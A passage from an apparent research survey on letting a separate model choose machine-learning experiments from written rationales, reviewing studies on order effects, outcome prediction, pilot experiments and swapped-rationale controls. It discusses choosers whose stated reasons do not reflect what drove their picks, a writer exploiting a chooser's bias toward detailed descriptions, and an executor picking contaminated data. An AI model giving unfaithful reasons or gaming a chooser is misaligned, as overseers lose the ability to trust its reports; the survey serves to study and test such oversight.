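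Claude Opus 4.6 picked the sounder design about 66% of the time, but it was right in both presentation orders for only 43% of pairs, so its answer changed with the order for about 46% of them. The newer Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 were right 86% to 88% of the time and in both orders for 78% to 79% of pairs, so their answers changed for 14% to 20%. Some of these changes are random, since each model usually answered only once per order. The benchmark also leaves out pairs that several models found easy, so order matters less for typical pairs than these figures suggest. But when a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order that showed the sound design first.

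A reader of the models' reasoning would have trouble noticing that the order of the designs affected the choice, because each argument was about the designs' content. When Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, its reasoning for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. With the designs swapped, it argued for the flawed one. In one example, a model treated excluding certain failures from a win rate as a warning sign, then praised the same exclusion after the swap.

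Ebadian and colleagues also found that models favoured flawed designs that looked more specific or more conventional. A writer could exploit this by describing its preferred experiment in more detail than the others.

Shuffling helps with the effect of position, especially when the chooser combines its answers from several orders. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) found this for much longer lists. Having the chooser score each proposal separately removes the order, but in the tests by Ebadian and colleagues, this lowered every model's accuracy by 4 to 19 percentage points. The best model, Opus 5, was right for only 68.8% of pairs with separate scoring, where guessing would give 50%.

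### Predicting the score with and without the code

Kanke's results depend on the thresholds and on the auditors' taste. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) avoid both in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* by asking models to predict a measured score. They used eight small tasks from past Kaggle competitions (public machine learning contests), such as detecting toxic comments and predicting taxi fares. Three models proposed changes to a working solution, implemented them and trained the result, which gave 269 usable ideas with known outcomes.

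Five models then predicted the new score for each idea from the task, the current code and its score, a description of the idea, and the code that implemented it. To compare tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the changes on that task. Their main measure was $R^2$, the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes. It ranged from 0.13 for Kimi K3 to 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5.

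$R^2$ fell for the three strongest models when they were given the description without the code that implemented it. Most of the differences were within the error bars, and the only clear one was for Opus 5.5, between the description alone and a version that added the code, a summary of the data and 20 sample rows. So a strong chooser probably does worse when it can't see how the experiment will be implemented, but how much worse is uncertain. A real text-only chooser would do worse still, because even the description-only version included the current solution's code and score.

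More reasoning made a clearer difference. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, $R^2$ rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, but it hardly changed for the two weakest models. Letting a strong chooser reason for longer may therefore make up for some of the information it lacks, and this uses few resources compared with an eight-hour training run.

A description is useful for choosing an experiment only if it determines what the experiment will be. To test this, Bansal and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implement their own ideas and the other's. For 58 of 66 ideas, the two versions scored within $0.25\sigma$ of each other, and 25 pairs had identical scores. This is good evidence that a precise description is enough, but the figure overstates how good. Many of the ideas in the main dataset changed the score by less than $0.25\sigma$,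 and an idea that has almost no effect will score about the same whoever implements it.

The exceptions included ideas that left important choices open, such as which extra data to use. For the agent with one GPU, an example would be "add more web text". A chooser could approve this idea for good reasons, and the executor could then pick the collection that contains validation documents.

Some descriptions in the experiment left out what their writer believed. Bansal and colleagues wanted failures as well as successes, so for half of the ideas they asked for changes that the model expected to lower the score. The description had to give the motivation that a supporter would give, without hinting at the expected result. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in regularisation, a penalty on large weights, for part of a system that identifies dog breeds. It argued that this would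 suit the small number of examples per breed. Opus 5.5, which saw the code as well as the description, was not persuaded by this argument and predicted that the score would get worse by $1.29\sigma$. GPT-6 Astra had also expected a worse score, but the score improved by $1.00\sigma$.

The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas. This removes one objection to letting a fresh copy of the model that wrote the descriptions choose the experiments.

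### Turning a loss in $R^2$ into a loss in research value

According to Bansal and colleagues, the idea that a model ranks highest improves on the average idea by, on average, $\sqrt{R^2}$ times as much as the best idea does, where $R^2$ is that of the model's predictions.

To see where this comes from, let $P$ be the predicted gain and $A$ the actual gain, each measured from its average in standard deviations. If they follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation $\rho = \sqrt{R^2}$, then

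$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid P] = \rho P.$$

Among $n$ candidates, the highest $P$ and the highest $A$ have the same average, $m_n$. The best idea therefore gains $m_n$ on average, and the top-ranked idea gains $\rho\, m_n$, which is a fraction $\rho$ of the best idea's gain for any $n$.

Suppose the agent with one GPU has eight candidate experiments whose gains have a standard deviation of 1 point on the validation score. For eight candidates, $m_8$ is about 1.42. Nobody has measured how far $R^2$ falls when a chooser sees only a rationale, so suppose it falls from 0.49 to 0.35, as it did when Opus 5.5 used the lowest reasoning setting.

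| | $R^2$ | $\sqrt{R^2}$ | Expected gain over the average candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser sees everything | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 × 1.42 = 0.99 points |
| Chooser sees only the rationale | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.59 × 1.42 = 0.84 points |

The rationale-only chooser loses about 0.15 points per experiment, or 15% of the gain from choosing well, while $R^2$ fell by 29%. Research value is proportional to the square root of $R^2$, so a small percentage fall in $R^2$ lowers research value by about half that percentage.

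The 0.70 is probably too high for a real shortlist. Half of Bansal and colleagues' ideas were meant to fail, and it is easier to tell those from promising ones than to compare eight experiments that an agent expects to work. $R^2$ also varied widely between tasks, from 0.94 for Opus 5.5 on toxic comments to 0.39 on dog breeds. The gains weren't normally distributed, since most ideas changed performance little and a few changed it a lot. If nearly all the value lies in one or two experiments, the average loss is a poor guide to how often a chooser would miss them.

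The rule works if the predictions merely rise and fall with the outcomes, but the fixed formula from the worked example also requires them to be the right size, because it weighs each expected gain against the GPU hours required. Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large changes. Opus 5.5's prediction moved by only $0.61\sigma$ for each $\sigma$ of actual change.

The predictions should not be scaled up to correct for this. A forecaster with imperfect information should predict less extreme changes than the ones that occur, and a well-calibrated forecaster with the same $R^2$ would have a slope of 0.49. Opus 5.5's slope was 0.61, so its predictions were, if anything, too large. The average actual change per unit of predicted change was 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. The program should therefore count a predicted gain of 1 point as about 0.8 points before it subtracts the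 cost of the GPU hours.

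## Research agents that hand the choice to a separate model

A chooser that accurately predicts the results of finished experiments might still not help a working agent, because each choice affects which experiments the agent proposes next. Foster and colleagues tested this by adding a chooser, which they call a research preference model, to the research agent AIRA-dojo.

AIRA-dojo keeps the solutions it has tried in a tree, each with its code and validation score. It usually takes the best solution so far, writes a changed version and runs it. With the chooser added, it writes 15 changed versions. The chooser compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner.

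In each match, the chooser reads both candidates' plans and code, along with as many earlier solutions and scores as fit in its context window. Prompted to act as a principal investigator with a compute budget, it works through five questions, such as how easy the code would be to extend, and then answers A or B. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, writes the candidates and chooses between them, so no gain can come from using a stronger model as the chooser.

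### What the chooser adds

Foster and colleagues ran the agent ten times on each of 20 tasks involving text or tables, giving each run 24 hours on one GPU. A score of 0 is the worst result any agent got on that task, and 1 is the best published result when the benchmark came out.

| How the agent picks the version to run | Final score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
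| Chooser reads the candidates and reasons | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| Chooser also gets findings from pilot experiments | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Oracle that knows every validation score | 0.748 | not given |

The oracle runs all 15 versions and keeps the best, but only the best version's running time counts. No real agent could do this, so the oracle's score is a rough upper limit on what choosing one step at a time can achieve. Choosing by reading the candidates closes about 42% of the gap between random picking and the oracle, and adding pilots raises that to about 70%.

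The evidence for a gain is fairly weak. On the same task, a random run with the reading chooser beats a random run without it about 59% of the time. The 95% confidence interval starts at 50.7%, barely above an even chance. The figure for the pilot version is also 59%, so it is unclear whether pilots improve on reading alone. The clock excludes the reading chooser's thinking time, but this is only 0.66 hours per run, and including it lowers the score to 0.708.

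Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar benefit in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*. Their agent writes ten candidates, and a chooser model picks one to run. Compared with the same agent without a chooser, it reached its best performance in about a sixth of the time and outperformed 6% more human contestants on five scientific tasks. But the chooser was the reasoning version of the model that wrote the code, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning.

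To test the chooser faster, Foster and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of candidates from old runs on image, video and audio tasks. The chooser had to predict which candidate in each pair would lead to the better test score, either directly or through later versions built on it.

| Chooser | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.44% |
| Majority vote of the three | 68.04% |
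| Arbiter that reads all three models' reasoning | 69.35% |
| GPT-5 with 5 minutes of pilots | 78.52% |
| GPT-5 with 30 minutes of pilots | 82.78% |
| GPT-5 with 4 hours of pilots | 84.02% |

A chooser with 67% accuracy can make a knockout much better than a random pick. With 15 candidates, the winner has to get through about four rounds. If the chooser were right in 67% of matches whatever the opponent, the best candidate would win about 20% of the time ($0.67^4$), compared with 7% for a random pick.

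Foster and colleagues conclude from the arbiter's result that weighing arguments works better than counting votes. That is plausible, but the arbiter also receives the candidates, the earlier solutions and each model's vote. Its accuracy is 1.3 points higher than the majority vote's, and with 1,000 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

### What a text-only chooser would miss

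The reading chooser writes its reasons before its answer, but it can see all the evidence while writing them, so the grade of separation is order-only.

Foster and colleagues searched 8,715 of these reasoning traces for references to earlier scores. Choosers that cited at least five different scores were right 81.2% of the time, and those that cited none were right 65.1% of the time. Citing the scores may not have caused the better choices, because a pair with many relevant earlier results may be easier to judge, and a chooser can cite a score that had no effect on its pick.

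There is better evidence that earlier results help. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model predicted the gains from 160 changes to the training of a small model. The rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.609 at the lowest reasoning effort and 0.648 at the highest. Giving the model 320 records of past experiments raised the correlation to 0.892 at the lowest effort. A simple statistical method that looks up the most similar past experiments reached 0.78.

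A separate model given only the written rationale would have none of these records, so handing it the choice could reduce research performance much more for an agent with a long history than for one starting a new project.

### Pilot experiments as written evidence

When Foster and colleagues had a chooser pick the final solution from several that had already run, it did worse than taking the one with the highest validation score. Even a crude measurement can be more useful than a careful reading of the code, which is a good reason to run small pilots before choosing.

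In the pilot version, one agent gets the candidates, a copy of the working environment and about five minutes of computing time, though it is told it has 45 minutes because it otherwise tended to stop early. It writes and runs small experiments, such as training both candidates on part of the data. It then has to submit the reasoning behind its experiments, the results and its findings in plain text. After each submission, another model call suggests the most useful next pilot or ends the process. A final call reads the findings and picks a candidate.

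This is the closest Foster and colleagues come to a rationale-first design. The pilot agent is the writer and doesn't submit a selection. The final call is the chooser, but it doesn't get the earlier solutions that the reading chooser uses.

But the prompt for the final call also includes each candidate's code, although the published algorithm defines the decision as a function of the findings alone. The chooser can therefore judge the code directly and ignore the findings. The pilot agent's findings can also reveal its preference, because its instructions ask it to predict which candidate will do better and nothing stops it from including that prediction.

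A reader can check a pilot finding by rerunning the pilot, for example when the text says that candidate A scored two points higher on a tenth of the data. Readers can't check most other rationales this way, such as a writer's feeling that A looks promising.

Correct findings from a pilot can still mislead the chooser. Foster and colleagues found that the chooser did worse when pilots left out the learning-rate schedule or simplified the data augmentation (altering training examples to add variety). For the agent with one GPU, a five-minute pilot would stop long before the end of the full run, where the lower learning rate is supposed to help, so it would correctly show no difference. But a pilot of the contaminated web text might show a gain immediately.

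The higher final scores show that a separate step for choosing experiments can help, but not that the stated reasons are faithful. The agent's score could rise just as much if the chooser made its choice based on its impression of the code and then wrote reasons to match.

### Registering predictions before the pilots

The pilot agent can decide what counts as support after it has the results. *EviGraph*, a research agent by Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), makes this harder by giving each hypothesis a predicted outcome and a result that would count against it. One model call groups similar hypotheses and designs a small pilot for each group, with instructions not to pick a winner. After the pilots, a second call receives the plans, the registered predictions and the records of the runs. It picks the group with the best support, and only those hypotheses go on to full experiments. If no pilot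 gives adequate evidence, it must report that instead of guessing.

The second call doesn't receive the literature that inspired the hypotheses, which the writer had. It also has to justify its ranking by comparing predictions with observations, and a reader can check those comparisons. But it receives the run records directly, so its choice doesn't have to depend on the hypotheses' stated mechanisms. Ranking by support may also favour cautious predictions, since "web text will change the score" is easier to support than "web text will add two points".

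In the one run that Ren and colleagues describe in detail, the agent had three hypotheses, in two groups, about classifying short texts. Each group's pilot used ten news samples. If a classifier is right 70% of the time, its accuracy on ten samples has a standard error of about 14 points, so a pilot this small can detect only very large differences.

The winning hypothesis was about attention patterns inside a language model, but the gap in the literature it was supposed to address was that classifiers are needlessly complicated. A later check revealed the mismatch, and the agent rewrote the hypothesis, the experiment, the finding and the claim. The pilot had therefore supported a hypothesis that the agent then replaced, so an overseer who had approved the choice based on the pilot would have had to review it again.

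EviGraph scored 86.45% on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning topics, compared with 60.37% for the better of two other agents using the same language model. It's unclear how much the pilots contributed to EviGraph's score, because Ren and colleagues didn't test it without them. They argued that its parts are too closely connected to remove one cleanly.

### Choosing without any written reasons

Since a model's stated reasons might be unfaithful, one option is not to ask for them. In *Decision-Centric Research*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a small model to make research decisions in a single pass, without generating any text. The model receives a structured summary of the project, including the hypotheses, experiments and evidence, followed by a question and a list of options. The software then chooses the option whose label the model gives the highest probability.

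They tested it on 500 cases covering ten types of decision, such as whether the evidence is sufficient or what to do next.

| Model | All decisions | Choosing the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, with the project summary | 89.4% | 72.0% |
| Small model, without the summary | 27.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoning in text | 36.4% | 34.0% |

The small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did much better than DeepSeek, which is far larger and wrote about 1,370 tokens of reasoning per case. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the small model trained on 750 examples of the fixed rules that generated the cases and their correct answers. DeepSeek had no such training. On an earlier version of the benchmark, an independent model agreed with the rules' answers in 15 of 60 cases, about what random guessing would give. The results show that a small model can learn a fixed set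 of rules, but they don't show that it has good research judgement.

Mule and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training the same eight-billion-parameter model both with and without written reasoning. The version that answered directly was right 77.1% of the time, and the version that reasoned first was right 71.35% of the time. But the reasoning version did better on a test set that other researchers had built. Mule and colleagues also trained the two versions by different methods, so their results don't settle whether reasoning lowers accuracy. Zheng and colleagues gave their chooser no special training, and it was right 61.3% of the time with reasoning and 55.9% without.

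Zeng and colleagues' model gives an overseer a probability for each option. They use separate cases to set a cutoff, then list every option above it, aiming to include the correct answer 95% of the time. With the project summary, the lists averaged 1.5 options and contained the correct answer in 97.1% of cases. Without the summary, they averaged 3.6 options for nearly the same coverage. A person could review only the decisions where the list has more than one option.

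The probabilities are less useful for choosing what to do next than for judging whether the evidence is sufficient. In an earlier test with a larger version of the model, its confidence in choices about what to do next differed from its actual accuracy by about 23 points on average. Given one correct and one incorrect choice, the model was more confident in the correct one only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. For judgments about whether the evidence was sufficient, the figures were 5.5 points and 88%.

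A model like this could still serve as the chooser in a rationale-first design. If a writer turned the raw logs into the project summary and the small model received nothing else, the choice would depend on a readable text. But the summary would describe the project, and the chooser's reason for preferring one option would stay unwritten. Zeng and colleagues' comparison with and without the summary resembles the no-rationale control, although they trained a separate model for each condition.

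### The missing control

None of these studies includes the swapped-rationale control from the worked example. For Foster and colleagues' pilot version, a full set of tests would change what the final call receives:

| The final call receives | What the result would measure |
|---|---|
| Code and the real findings | Normal accuracy |
| Code only | What the chooser would pick anyway |
| Code, and findings rewritten to favour the other candidate | How often the choice follows the findings |
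| Findings only, with neutral labels for the candidates | Whether the findings are sufficient, and what hiding the code costs |

In the existing results, GPT-5 was right 64.66% of the time when it only read the candidates and 78.52% with short pilots, so the two versions must have picked differently on at least 13.9% of the pairs. The findings from the pilots probably caused most of those differences, but the two versions also have different prompts, and only the version without pilots gets the earlier solutions. A swap would isolate the effect of the findings.

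Changing the results and the explanations separately would also help. If the choice changes with the numbers but not with the pilot agent's explanations of them, the findings work like inputs to a fixed formula.

Zheng and colleagues ran something close to this control. Their chooser compares two programs with the help of a written report on the dataset. It was right 56.7% of the time with the code alone, 56.8% with an irrelevant report and 61.3% with the correct one, so the improvement came from the report's content rather than the extra text. But an irrelevant report is easy to recognise and ignore, so a plausible report that pointed to the other program would be a harder test.

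In the same experiment, the chooser scored only 59.0% when it got the raw statistics behind the report. Putting the evidence into words slightly improved the choices, the opposite of a legibility penalty. The report's writer may have helped by spelling out what the statistics implied, for example that accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare.

The swap wouldn't reveal influences that the chooser leaves out of its own reasoning. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes a way to look for these. Models judged pairs of summaries that were falsely labeled as written by a language model or an older program, and were then shown the true labels. The summaries stayed the same, but ordinary judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Judges that first had to write down evidence with quotations, then score from those notes, changed 5% to 22%. All the judges were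 small models, so the rates may be quite different for current ones. For research choices, one could label a candidate as the work of a stronger model and check whether the chooser's picks change while its reasons still discuss only the code.

Anyone with the saved findings from Foster and colleagues' 1,000 pairs could test each condition in the table without running new pilots. Each condition would take 1,000 more calls to a language model, plus the calls to rewrite the findings.
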